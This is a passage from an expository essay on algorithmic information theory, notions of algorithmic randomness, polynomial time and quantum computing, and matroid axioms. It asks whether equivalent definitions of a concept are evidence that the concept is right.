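The two quantities cannot differ widely, because a string with enough long programs must also have a shorter one. For example, 1,024 programs of 110 bits are together as probable as a single program of 100 bits, so the theorem guarantees that a string with that many 110-bit programs also has a program of about 100 bits, give or take the constant. The proof uses a procedure that runs all programs in parallel and keeps a running total of the probability of each string. Whenever the total for *x* reaches a new power of one half, say 2⁻ᵏ, the procedure gives *x* a new codeword of *k* + 1 bits. The codewords never use up more than the available probability,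 so they can always be chosen so that none is the beginning of another. A fixed program can repeat this procedure to find which string a codeword belongs to. That program followed by the codeword is therefore a short program for *x*.

Prediction calls for a different type of machine, called monotone, which prints its output as it runs and need never stop. *Km*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that makes this machine's output begin with *x*, and the matching probability is Solomonoff's *M*(*x*). Levin conjectured that *Km*(*x*) and −log *M*(*x*) also differ by at most a constant, but Gács disproved this in 1983. *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity* uses his result to show that no constant bounds the gap. Gács and Vitányi give an upper bound of 2 log *Km*(*x*), which is about 40 bits when *Km*(*x*) is a million.

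In the quantum case, people also have to choose a definition of complexity. They can describe a quantum state by a program of ordinary bits, but such a program can in general only specify a state close to the right one, so the definition has to penalize the error. They can use a program of quantum bits, which may contain the state itself. Or they can start from probability, as Gács did and as *Gacs Algorithmic Complexity on Hilbert Spaces and Some of its Applications* (2015) does in applying his approach to physical systems that change over time. The invariance theorem doesn't help with this choice, because it only compares machines under a single definition.

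### How much comes from computability

Once Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin had all chosen to measure programs on a universal machine, their agreement up to a constant was almost guaranteed, because universal machines can imitate one another. Their agreement therefore mostly repeats Turing's discovery of universal machines. A narrower theory would not have produced it. Müller points out that no machine that always stops can imitate all the others that do, by the same diagonal argument that shows the primitive recursive functions leave out some computable functions. A theory that measured descriptions using only primitive recursive functions would therefore have had no universal machine and no invariance theorem of this kind.

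Any mistake in the theory of computability would also carry over to the three definitions. If people could calculate by rote a function that no Turing machine can compute, they might be able to describe some strings far more briefly than any program does, and all three would exclude those descriptions.

The coding theorem is better evidence that program length is a good measure, because it does not follow just from machines being able to imitate one another. Monotone machines can also imitate one another, but the corresponding statement is false for them. Solomonoff's interest in probability and Kolmogorov's interest in description could have led to different quantities, but on prefix machines they led to the same one.

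The three definitions also share the assumption that running time doesn't matter, and none of this tests it. A short program counts as a short description even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to finish. Gács gives the example of pseudorandom sequences, which pass many practical tests of randomness even though short programs generate them. Their complexity is very low, but someone who doesn't know the program may have no feasible way to discover that. Levin proposed a variant, *Kt*, that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. On this measure a 100-bit program that runs for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as 1,100 bits, so if it produces a 500-bit string that has no quicker short program, writing the string out in full counts as fewer bits.

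## Random sequences: several rival notions, each with equivalent definitions

A fair coin produces any particular series of fifty heads and tails with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, including the one that strictly alternates, so probability theory alone doesn't explain why that series looks suspicious. The length of the shortest program that outputs the series explains it better, but for a finite series this length depends on the chosen machine. The invariance theorem limits the difference between machines to a constant. Most definitions of randomness are about infinite sequences, where that constant no longer matters.

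### Von Mises and the gambler

The applied mathematician Richard von Mises proposed the first such definition in 1919. He wanted random sequences to be the subject matter of probability theory, as lines and planes are of geometry. He required the proportion of 1s in a random sequence of 1s and 0s to approach a limit. The proportion also had to approach the same limit in every infinite subsequence that a gambler could pick out by a rule, using only the earlier terms to decide whether to include each one. The sequence 101010… fails because a gambler who picks every other term, starting with the first, gets only 1s.

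Von Mises didn't specify which rules he allowed. Erich Kamke objected in 1933 that for any sequence there is a list of the places where its 1s occur. If "pick the places on this list" counts as a rule, no sequence is random. Abraham Wald showed a few years later that random sequences exist if the allowed rules can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In 1940 Church suggested allowing exactly the computable rules, since a gambler can't use a system without a way to work out when to bet. The later definitions of randomness also rely on computability.

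The French mathematician Jean Ville found a different problem. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, then with probability 1 the lead keeps changing between heads and tails. Ville proved that, for any numbered list of rules, some sequence meets both of von Mises's requirements although its 1s never fall behind its 0s. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, point out that Wald's construction already produces such a sequence. Suppose there are two rules. Each new term is one that both rules would pick, or only the first, or only the second, or neither. Wald fills each of these four groups with 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Each rule picks two whole groups, so in the long run half of its terms are 1s. But within every group the 1s are level or one ahead, so they are never behind in the sequence as a whole.

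A gambler who can vary the stakes will get rich on such a sequence, as Zaffora Blando (2015) explains in *From von Mises' Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic Martingales*. If the lead of the 1s grows without limit, betting a small fixed sum on 1 every time is enough. Otherwise, some lead keeps recurring and is, after some point, the smallest that occurs. From then on, whenever the lead is at that value, the next term must be a 1. The gambler doesn't know which case applies, but can divide the starting money among strategies for all of them.

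Ville therefore replaced von Mises's rules with betting strategies, which he called martingales. If *m*(*x*) is the gambler's money after the terms *x*, betting at even odds means that

*m*(*x*) = (*m*(*x*0) + *m*(*x*1)) / 2

and *m* may never be negative. A strategy wins if the money eventually exceeds every limit. Ville proved that for any set of sequences with probability 0, some strategy wins against all of them.

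Von Mises accepted Ville's theorem about the 1s but saw no need to change his definition. Zaffora Blando, following Michiel van Lambalgen, defends him, arguing that he only wanted enough randomness to support a frequency theory of probability. If so, he and Ville were trying to define different concepts.

### Tests, programs and bets

Each sequence has probability 0, so no sequence can avoid all sets of probability 0. Per Martin-Löf, a Swedish student who had spent a year with Kolmogorov in Moscow, realized that a sequence can avoid every such set that an algorithm can describe. In his 1966 definition, a test is a series of sets U₁, U₂, U₃, …, where Uᵢ has probability at most 2⁻ⁱ. For each set, an algorithm lists the beginnings that put a sequence in it. A sequence fails the test if it is in every Uᵢ, and it is Martin-Löf random if it passes every test.

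Consider a sequence whose even-numbered terms are all 0 and whose other terms come from coin tosses. It fails the test in which Uᵢ contains the sequences whose first *i* even-numbered terms are 0. It is also compressible, because a program for its first *n* terms needs to contain only about half of them. A gambler can also double their money at every even-numbered term by betting it all on 0.

Claus-Peter Schnorr and Leonid Levin showed in the early 1970s that these three kinds of failure always go together. As Franklin and Porter (2019) set out in *Key Developments in Algorithmic Randomness*, the following are equivalent for any infinite sequence A:

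- A passes every Martin-Löf test.
- For some constant *c*, the first *n* terms of A have prefix complexity at least *n* − *c*, whatever *n* is.
- No martingale wins against A if a machine can approximate its values from below.

To turn a test into a compression, we give each beginning listed for U₂ᵢ a codeword *i* bits shorter. We can arrange the list so that no beginning extends another. Codewords of full length would use up at most 2⁻²ⁱ of the available probability. Shortening them by *i* bits multiplies that bound by 2ⁱ, to 2⁻ⁱ, and the total over all *i* is at most 1, so there are enough codewords. If a sequence fails the test, these codewords compress it by as many bits as we like.

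To turn a test into a betting strategy, the gambler sets aside at most 2⁻ⁱ for each Uᵢ and bets so that this money always equals the chance, given the terms seen so far, that the sequence will be in Uᵢ. The money reaches 1 once the sequence is certain to be in Uᵢ, so the gambler's total grows without limit on a sequence that is in all the sets. The gambler can only approximate these chances from below, because the machine may always add more beginnings to its list. Conversely, the chance that a strategy ever turns 1 into 2ⁱ by fair bets is at most 2⁻ⁱ, so the sets of sequences on which it does this, one for each i, form a test.

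In 1993 Jean-Paul Delahaye defended the Martin-Löf-Chaitin thesis, which holds that the intuitively random sequences are exactly the Martin-Löf random ones. Its supporters usually compare it to Church's thesis and cite the equivalence theorem.

The three definitions are much less independent than Church's and Turing's, though. Schnorr took up the subject after reading notes of Martin-Löf's lectures. The incompressibility definition also had to be changed before it agreed with the others. Martin-Löf first tried requiring the plain complexity of the first *n* terms to stay within a constant of *n*, but found that no sequence satisfies this. Using prefix complexity solved the problem. Another option is to keep plain complexity and require it to be at least *n* − *c* only for infinitely many *n*. Joseph Miller, and independently André Nies, Frank Stephan and Sebastiaan Terwijn, proved that this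 gives a stricter notion, called 2-randomness. The idea that random sequences are incompressible therefore doesn't lead to Martin-Löf randomness by itself.

### Small changes give other notions

Turing machines with two tapes compute the same functions as those with one, but Franklin and Porter note that changing a technical detail in the definition of Martin-Löf randomness often produces a different notion of randomness.

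Schnorr made two such changes himself. A sequence is computably random if no martingale wins against it whose values a machine can compute to any accuracy, from above as well as below. It is Schnorr random if no such martingale wins at a noticeable rate. This means that the gambler's money must infinitely often exceed a target that grows without limit and that a machine can compute in advance. Both notions have equivalent definitions of their own:

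| Notion | Tests | Programs | Bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin-Löf | Uᵢ has probability at most 2⁻ⁱ | Any prefix machine | Approximable from below |
| Computable | Also, a computable distribution limits how much of Uᵢ can follow each beginning | Prefix machines with a similar limit | Computable |
| Schnorr | Uᵢ has probability exactly 2⁻ⁱ | Prefix machines with a computable probability of stopping | Computable, and winning at a noticeable rate |

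Nies and Shafer (2018), in *Randomness Notions and Reverse Mathematics*, give the main ordering, from strictest to most lenient:

2-random ⇒ weakly 2-random ⇒ Martin-Löf random ⇒ computably random ⇒ Schnorr random

None of the arrows can be reversed. Tests for weak 2-randomness require only that the probability of Uᵢ shrink to 0, however slowly. For 2-randomness, the machine that runs the test may look up which programs stop. Another notion, Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness, lets the gambler bet on the terms in any order. In 2019 Franklin and Porter still listed it as an open question whether this is the same as Martin-Löf randomness.

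A sequence of coin tosses satisfies all five notions in the ordering with probability 1, so tossing coins can't help anyone choose between them. The notions disagree only on special sequences, such as the binary digits of Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a universal prefix machine stops when its input is a series of coin tosses. These digits are Martin-Löf random. But a machine can approximate Ω by running all programs for longer and longer and adding up the probabilities of those that have stopped, and each digit of the approximation changes only finitely often before it settles. In 2008 Daniel Osherson and Scott Weinstein argued that a truly random sequence could not be this close to computable, and they preferred weak 2-randomness, which excludes Ω.

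### Schnorr's reason for a weaker notion

Schnorr, by contrast, objected that Martin-Löf's definition excludes too much. He asked why a machine should have to approximate a gambler's money from below but not from above. He also pointed out that the winnings might grow so slowly that the gambler never notices. In his view, a sequence fails to be random only if there is "an effective process in which this failure becomes evident".

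The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Details Concerning Algorithmic Randomness* objects that having a property is not normally the same as there being good evidence of it. It also lists some awkward features of Schnorr randomness. Martin-Löf found a single universal test that every non-random sequence fails, but no Schnorr test can do this, because each one lets through some computable sequence. And if we split a Martin-Löf random sequence into its odd-numbered and even-numbered terms, knowing one half doesn't help to predict the other. There is a Schnorr random sequence in which a machine can compute each half from the other. (Kenshi Miyabe and Jason Rute have since shown that Schnorr random sequences do behave well if one restricts how a machine may consult the other half.)

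The most serious problem involves von Mises's requirement that selecting terms by a rule should not change their limiting frequency. Yongge Wang proved in 1996 that a computable selection rule can change the limiting frequency in some Schnorr random sequences, which a gambler could exploit. The encyclopedia describes this as a compelling reason to reject Schnorr's notion. However, Stijn Vermeeren proved in 2013 that this can't happen with computable rules that pick infinitely many terms from every sequence. Schnorr could reply that the other rules offer bets too rarely for anyone to notice the winnings.

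### Porter's argument

In *The Equivalence of Definitions of Algorithmic Randomness*, Porter (2021) denies that the equivalence of the definitions is evidence that they capture the intuitive conception of randomness. This is hard to dispute because Martin-Löf, computable and Schnorr randomness each have equivalent definitions by tests, programs and bets, but at most one of the three can match the intuitive idea exactly. Definitions of at least two of these notions are therefore equivalent without capturing that idea exactly. Zaffora Blando thinks the equivalence impressed people mainly because Martin-Löf randomness was the first notion to have all three kinds of definition.

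In the simple model of agreement used for Avogadro's number, this means that *q*, the chance that a further definition matches a mistaken one, is high. If the chance of a shared error is still 0.2, three agreeing definitions multiply the odds that they are right by about 4.8 when *q* is 0.1, but by only about 1.2 when *q* is 0.9. One reason *q* is high is that people looked for definitions to fit a notion they already had. In 2004, for example, Rod Downey and Evan Griffiths devised a new kind of machine to characterize Schnorr randomness by program length.

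Porter instead treats the equivalence theorems as instances of what he calls schematic equivalence. The proofs suggest one way to understand this. They turn sets of small probability into short codewords or profitable bets, and much the same works with different standards of what is effective. Each standard gives a different notion of randomness, with its own tests, programs and bets. For Porter, this account unifies the many definitions conceptually and explains why some of the research on them is worth doing, though the account itself doesn't favour any one standard.

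In *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness*, Porter had already proposed judging a definition by whether it captures a "notion of almost everywhere typicality" rather than by the intuitive conception. Something holds almost everywhere if the exceptions have probability 0. For example, Henri Lebesgue proved that a function whose graph rises and falls by a finite total amount has a slope almost everywhere. The function |*x* − 1/3| has no slope at 1/3, where its graph has a corner, and the binary digits of 1/3, 0.010101…, are not random.

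This is part of a general pattern in which different classes of functions correspond to different notions of randomness. A number has Martin-Löf random digits exactly when every computable function of bounded variation is differentiable at that number. It has Schnorr random digits exactly when the same holds for a narrower class, the absolutely continuous functions that are computable in a stricter sense. Under Porter's proposal, both notions are adequate, each for its own theorem. The encyclopedia expresses more doubt, because hardly anyone's intuitive idea of randomness involves derivatives.

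The first of these results goes back to Osvald Demuth, a Czech mathematician who worked on constructive analysis. According to Franklin and Porter, he discovered Martin-Löf randomness independently. His discovery is better evidence for the concept than a definition designed to match it would be, but he also independently discovered computable randomness, a rival notion.

### The case for Martin-Löf randomness

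A better defence of Martin-Löf's definition is that it passes tests it could have failed, as the lambda calculus did when Kleene tried one function after another. Martin-Löf random sequences obey the standard laws of probability, including the one that Ville's counterexample breaks. Computable selection rules don't change their frequencies, and neither half of such a sequence helps to predict the other. The encyclopedia suggests that considerations like these might justify some continued support for the Martin-Löf-Chaitin thesis. They are good reasons for a definition to be at least as strict as Martin-Löf's, but they give no reason to reject a stricter one, because 2-random sequences have all these properties too.

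Franklin (2021), in *A Church-Turing Thesis for Randomness?*, accepts that some of the evidence for the thesis is comparable to the evidence for Church's. She then considers three desirable properties of random sequences and finds that Martin-Löf random sequences don't necessarily have them to a greater degree than other kinds. Her discussion includes computational weakness. Antonín Kučera and Péter Gács proved that a machine can compute any sequence, however complicated, from some Martin-Löf random sequence, although one might expect a random sequence to be useless for computing anything in particular. For instance, a machine can work out which programs stop from the digits of Ω, but not from any weakly 2-random sequence. Franklin doesn't think that any other notion would be a better basis for a thesis, and she considers a consensus unlikely.

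## Polynomial time and the challenge from quantum computing

A function counts as computable even if every program for it would run for longer than the age of the universe. In the mid-1960s Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds separately proposed a narrower class, polynomial time, for the calculations that people can carry out in practice. A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of length *n* is at most a constant multiple of some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such programs can solve.

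Edmonds had found a fast way to pair things up. Suppose a teacher wants to put students into as many pairs as possible, but not every two students are willing to work together. The teacher could try every arrangement, but the number of arrangements grows exponentially with the size of the class. Edmonds's method takes about *n*⁴ steps for a class of *n* students. He couldn't express this improvement using the theory of computability, because both methods eventually finish. Cobham was asking whether multiplication is harder than addition, and he wanted an answer that didn't depend on the machine.

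Polynomial time is a suitable limit for the class P because a polynomial-time program can call another and still run in polynomial time. If a program calls an *n*² procedure *n* times, the calls take *n*³ steps, which is still polynomial but would exceed a fixed limit of *n*².

Polynomial time matches what people can compute in practice only roughly. A program that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but is useless. The simplex method, which companies use to plan production, takes exponentially many steps on some contrived inputs but is fast on nearly all real ones. Leonid Khachiyan published a polynomial-time method for the same problem, linear programming, in 1979, but it was slower in practice.

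### One tape or several

Suppose a machine has to check whether a word of 1,000 letters reads the same backwards. With two tapes, it can copy the word onto the second tape, return to the start of the first, and compare the two copies in opposite directions, which takes about 3,000 steps. With one tape, it has to carry each letter to the far end of the word to compare it, which takes about 500,000 steps. Fred Hennie proved in 1965 that the number of steps this check takes on one tape must grow in proportion to the square of the word's length.

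The slowdown never gets much worse than that. A one-tape machine can imitate a machine with several tapes by storing their contents side by side, so that each of its squares holds one symbol from every tape, with marks to show where the other machine is reading. For each step of the original, it sweeps across the used part of its tape and back. In *t* steps the original can't get further than *t* squares along any tape, so each round trip takes at most about 2*t* moves and the whole imitation takes at most about 2*t*².

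A program that takes *n*³ steps on several tapes therefore takes about 2*n*⁶ on one. For *n* = 100, that is 2 × 10¹² steps instead of a million, which would take half an hour on a machine that does a billion steps a second. A program that takes 2ⁿ steps would need 40 trillion years on the same machine.

The extended Church-Turing thesis generalizes from cases like this. In *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?*, Copeland and Shagrir (2019) formulate it as the claim that any problem that takes time *t* in some "general and reasonable" model of computation takes at most a polynomial in *t* on a one-tape Turing machine. Some theorists call this the Cobham-Edmonds thesis, and some versions let the Turing machine toss coins. Unlike the original thesis, it is about speed, and machines rather than people.

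### Definitions without a clock

In the 1980s Neil Immerman and Moshe Vardi independently found a definition of P in logic, which applies to properties of finite structures such as a network of towns and roads. First-order logic can express that every town has a road to another town, but not that every town can be reached from every other, because the journey might have any number of stages.

Immerman and Vardi added a way to define a relation by repeating a rule until nothing changes. For example, you can reach town *y* from town *x* if they are the same town, or if a road leads from *x* to a town from which you can reach *y*. We start with no pairs of towns and apply the rule repeatedly. Each round can only add pairs, and *n* towns make only *n*² pairs, so the process stops after at most *n*² rounds. A machine can therefore check any property defined this way in polynomial time.

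They proved that the reverse also holds, so the extended logic can express every property that a machine can check in polynomial time, provided that the towns come in some order. Without an order, it can't express even a simple property such as whether the number of towns is odd. A Turing machine always has an order because someone has to list the towns on its tape.

Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook published another definition in 1992, based on recursion. Recursion can make results grow exponentially. Suppose *double*(*z*) goes through the digits of *z* one by one and produces a string twice as long. If we apply *double* once for each digit of a 100-digit input, the result has at least 2¹⁰⁰ digits. To prevent this, Bellantoni and Cook divided the inputs of each function into "normal" and "safe" ones. A recursion may go through the digits of a normal input only, and it may pass on its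 result so far only as a safe input. Since *double* goes through the digits of its input, that input must be normal, so a recursion can't apply *double* to its result so far. They proved that the functions one can build under this restriction are exactly those that a machine can compute in polynomial time.

Neither definition mentions a machine or a number of steps, which is a good reason to think that P is fundamental in Kleene's sense. The definitions are weaker evidence that P captures feasible computation, because Immerman, Vardi, Bellantoni and Cook all knew which class they wanted to describe, and their definitions don't address which computations can be finished in a practical amount of time.

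The lambda calculus was a better test, because Church designed it decades before anyone defined P. The obvious measure of time in it is the number of substitutions, but a formula such as λ*x*.*x*(*x*) makes two copies of its input, so a series of substitutions can double the length of a formula at every step. After 100 steps the formula could have 2¹⁰⁰ symbols, and a machine that wrote it out would need exponential time.

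In 2014 Beniamino Accattoli and Ugo Dal Lago proved that a machine can simulate the lambda calculus with only polynomial slowdown if the leftmost outermost substitution is always made first. Their method stores a repeated part once, with pointers to it, and copies it only when a later step depends on the copy. The final answer also stays in this compressed form. If no such simulation had been possible, one of the three original definitions of computability would have disagreed with Turing's about speed.

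### Machines that don't fit

Suppose a machine can multiply whole numbers of any length in a single step. If it starts with 2 and keeps squaring, it gets 4, then 16, then 256, and after 100 steps it has a number with about 4 × 10²⁹ digits. Adi Shamir showed in 1979 that if such a machine can also add, subtract and divide in single steps, it can factor an integer in a number of steps proportional to the integer's length. Every known method on a Turing machine needs far more steps.

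Theorists call this model unreasonable because any device has to at least read the digits of the numbers it multiplies, so it can't handle 10²⁹ digits as quickly as two. This reason isn't circular, since it would hold even if nobody had ever compared the model with a Turing machine. If we count a step for each digit, the model agrees with the others again.

Maurice Margenstern and Kenichi Morita studied cellular automata in the hyperbolic plane, a curved space in which the number of cells within *t* steps of a given cell grows exponentially with *t*. Such an automaton can send every candidate solution of a puzzle to a different cell and test them all at once, so it solves in polynomial time some problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time program. This model is harder to dismiss by looking at a single step, because each cell's rule is simple. To exclude it, we have to appeal to the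 shape of the space we live in, where a signal can reach only a volume proportional to *t*³ in time *t*.

Copeland and Shagrir quote Dorit Aharonov and Umesh Vazirani, who read "reasonable" as "physically realizable in principle." This reading avoids the circularity but turns the extended thesis into a claim about physics. The machines that yielded the same class P all obeyed classical physics, so their agreement could not show whether it was right to assume classical physics. That shared assumption was an obvious candidate for the kind of systematic error that worried Kreisel.

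### What a quantum computer might do faster

Describing the state of *n* quantum bits, or qubits, takes 2ⁿ numbers called amplitudes, one for each string of *n* ordinary bits. Measuring the qubits gives only one string, with a probability that depends on its amplitude. A quantum computer therefore can't try every answer and read off the right one. But amplitudes can be negative, so a program can sometimes make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel.

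Bernstein and Vazirani, whose quantum Turing machine needed a repair before it agreed with Turing's, also gave early evidence that quantum computers are faster than ordinary ones. Suppose a sealed box contains a secret string of *n* bits. When we put in any string of *n* bits, the box outputs whether the number of places where both strings have a 1 is odd or even. Each output is a single bit, so an ordinary computer needs *n* queries to find the secret, but a quantum computer needs only one. Bernstein and Vazirani nested such puzzles inside one another to obtain a gap larger than any polynomial. This doesn't refute the extended thesis, because an ordinary computer with access to the inside of the box might find the secret much faster.

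Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm finds the factors of a number without needing a sealed box. The idea behind it can be shown with 15. Dividing the successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, which repeat in a cycle of four. Half the cycle length is two, and 7² is 49. The number just below 49 is 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and the number just above is 50, which shares the factor 5. For a number with hundreds of digits, the cycle is usually far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer can work on all the powers at once and make the amplitudes cancel except where they reveal the length of the cycle. The number of steps is roughly the cube of the number of digits.

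Anyone who keeps the extended thesis has to believe either that nobody can build a large quantum computer, even in principle, or that ordinary computers can also factor numbers in polynomial time. Nobody has disproved the second possibility. Bernstein and Vazirani showed that an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one using only a polynomial amount of memory, though the simulation may take exponential time. Quantum computers are therefore consistent with the original Church-Turing thesis. The result also means that a proof that quantum computers are faster would show that some problems can be solved with polynomial memory but not in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. Whether such problems exist is a famous open question.

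Copeland and Shagrir say that the extended thesis is trivial if P = NP, that is, if ordinary computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Whether P = NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Their claim seems too strong, because nobody has shown that every problem a quantum computer can solve quickly is in NP.

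Most known large quantum speedups depend on some special structure, such as the repeating cycle in Shor's algorithm. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth*, proved part of a conjecture that they must. They showed that if a quantum program queries the bits of its input in a fixed number of rounds, with many queries in each, a classical program can simulate it on most inputs with only polynomially more queries. The conjecture remains open for programs with many rounds.

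### A second class with many definitions

Different quantum models also define the same class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Andrew Yao proved in 1993 that quantum Turing machines and quantum circuits can simulate each other with polynomial overhead. Others later proved the same for machines that compute only by measuring qubits prepared in advance, and for machines that braid exotic particles around one another. In 2000, Edward Farhi and colleagues proposed a model in which a physical system changes slowly until it settles into the answer. They hoped to use it on very hard search problems, so they were not trying to reproduce the existing class. In 2004, Aharonov and colleagues proved that this model is equivalent too.

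All these models assume standard quantum mechanics, in which amplitudes combine linearly. Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd showed in 1998 that a slight departure from linearity could let a machine solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. If physicists found such a departure, all the quantum models would be too narrow in the same way.

The classical and quantum polynomial-time classes each have many equivalent definitions, as do Martin-Löf and Schnorr randomness. Most theorists believe that the two classes differ. If they do, at most one contains exactly what physical machines can compute efficiently, and we can't determine which by counting definitions.

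Experiments might show that quantum computers can efficiently do things ordinary computers cannot. In 2019 Google had a 53-qubit processor carry out randomly chosen operations and produce strings with the right probabilities, a task that is hard for ordinary computers but otherwise almost useless. Others later matched the result on ordinary computers. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, argues that the larger experiments since then, on up to 98 qubits, show a quantum advantage, though he admits that fewer than half of his colleagues seem to agree. Nobody can check the largest experiments directly, so researchers estimate their accuracy from smaller or modified ones.

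Factoring the numbers used in cryptography is a much bigger job, which Hangleiter estimates would take a few thousand logical qubits and billions of operations. A logical qubit is spread over several physical ones so that the machine can detect and correct errors. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) describes runs by Quantinuum and JPMorganChase with up to 12 logical qubits, which did not establish protection against errors for the whole computation. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, reports a calculation with 70. The hardware is improving quickly, but nobody has yet used it to show that the extended thesis fails for a problem like factoring.

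### Between polynomial and exponential

In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that one of its AI models found for some problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers had chosen these problems for new encryption standards because they seemed hard even for quantum computers. The algorithm applies to lattices with extra algebraic structure, so it is another case of a speedup that depends on structure.

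The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. For lattices of a fixed rank (the number of structured blocks they are built from), the running time is *n* to a power proportional to log *n*, where *n* measures the size of each block. Aaronson (2026) first wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. After the paper came out, he added in an update, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), that the running time also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank.

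That matters because the standards gain security from a higher rank, while *n* stays at 256. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version. The group expects improvements, but for now the older attacks require much less computation.

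The robustness of P does not by itself justify drawing the line at polynomial time, because the class of problems solvable in quasi-polynomial time also stays the same if we square the running time or use one program inside another. Choosing polynomials needs a separate argument about what is feasible. The quasi-polynomial function *n*^(log₂ *n*) eventually outgrows every polynomial, but it is smaller than *n*¹⁰ until *n* reaches 1,024.

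### Problems that fell together

Many theorists also study exact powers of *n*, which can depend on the machine. The textbook method for finding the shortest route between every pair of *n* towns is to take each town in turn and check, for every pair, whether going through that town is shorter, which takes about *n*³ checks. For decades nobody could lower the exponent, and the all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis was that no method could.

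Theorists proved that this problem is linked to many others, so that a lower exponent for any one of them would give a lower exponent for all. The others include finding the second-shortest route between two towns, and finding the edits with the lowest total weight that turn one tree diagram into another, which biologists use to compare RNA molecules.

In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that takes about *n*^2.9995 steps. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended it. It turns the problem into one of taking many small sets and counting the members shared by each pair on a given list. A known method of fast matrix multiplication counts the shared members for all possible pairs at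 once, and the new algorithm skips every part of that calculation that contributes only to unlisted pairs.

This saves work because the listed pairs share many intermediate results. In Karingula and Lovett's *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), the basic rule computes each answer by adding six products from a shared pool and subtracting one product specific to that answer.

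For a million towns, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 reduces the running time by less than one per cent, and the hidden constants are enormous. The same gap between theory and practice appeared later that month, when two papers refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponential time, and hundreds of other hardness results relied on it. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that one of the new algorithms tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

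The equivalences among the shortest-path problems remain correct, and through them the improvement on one problem extended to all the others. But they couldn't establish whether the problems were hard. The evidence for hardness was that people had tried and failed, and the equivalences seemed to strengthen it because a failure on any one problem counted as a failure on all of them. However, the failures were not independent if everyone lacked the same idea. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried a similar approach with other algebraic identities, without success.

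A 1970 proof showed that programs that only add numbers and pick the smaller of two need *n*³ operations. It is still valid, but it doesn't apply to the new algorithm, which also multiplies.

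## Matroids: one structure under many sets of axioms

Hardly anyone had an idea of a matroid before the American mathematician Hassler Whitney defined it in 1935, whereas people had ideas of calculation, randomness and practical computation long before anyone defined them. Whitney noticed that networks and vectors obey some of the same rules, and he defined a matroid as anything that obeys those shared rules. Mathematicians now have dozens of equivalent definitions.

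The rules are about independence. A set of edges in a network is independent if it contains no cycle, and a set of vectors is independent if none of them is a combination of the others. Take a triangle with edges *a*, *b* and *c*. Any two edges are independent, but all three form a cycle. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) behave the same way, because no two lie along one line but the third is the sum of the other two. We couldn't tell the edges from the vectors if we knew only which sets were independent.

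A matroid is a finite set in which we call some subsets independent, subject to three axioms that Oxley (2014), in *What is a matroid?*, attributes to Whitney:

- At least one set is independent.
- Every subset of an independent set is independent.
- If X and Y are independent and X has one more element than Y, then some element of X that is not in Y can join Y without making it dependent.

### Five descriptions of a triangle

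One can also describe a matroid without listing its independent sets, and recover them afterwards:

| Description | For the triangle | A set is independent if |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sets | Every set of edges except {*a*, *b*, *c*} | it is on the list |
| Bases: independent sets that no other element can join | {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *c*}, {*b*, *c*} | some basis contains it |
| Circuits: dependent sets that become independent if we remove any element | {*a*, *b*, *c*} | it contains no circuit |
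| Rank: the size of a set's largest independent subset | 0 for no edges, 1 for one, 2 for two or three | its rank equals its size |
| Closure: a set plus every element that would not raise its rank | One edge gives only itself, two give all three | none of its elements is in the closure of the rest |

These translations are easy. The equivalence theorems go further, because each description has its own axioms, stated without reference to the others. The main axiom for bases is that if we remove from one basis an element that a second basis lacks, we can replace it with an element of the second and get another basis. The main axiom for circuits is that if two different circuits share an element, removing that element from their union leaves a set that contains a circuit.

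A structure that is almost a matroid fails all of these axioms together. Suppose the independent sets are {*a*, *b*}, {*c*} and their subsets. Whitney's third axiom fails because neither *a* nor *b* can be added to {*c*} without creating a dependent set. Replacing *a* with *c* in the basis {*a*, *b*} gives {*b*, *c*}, which isn't a basis. The circuits {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *c*} share *c*, but {*a*, *b*} contains no circuit.

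Garrett Birkhoff, an early contributor to the theory, coined the word "cryptomorphic" in the 1960s for axiom systems that are equivalent but not obviously so. He never defined it formally. Gian-Carlo Rota popularized it among matroid theorists and wrote that the definitions of a matroid are "embarrassingly unrelated to each other."

### Who found matroids

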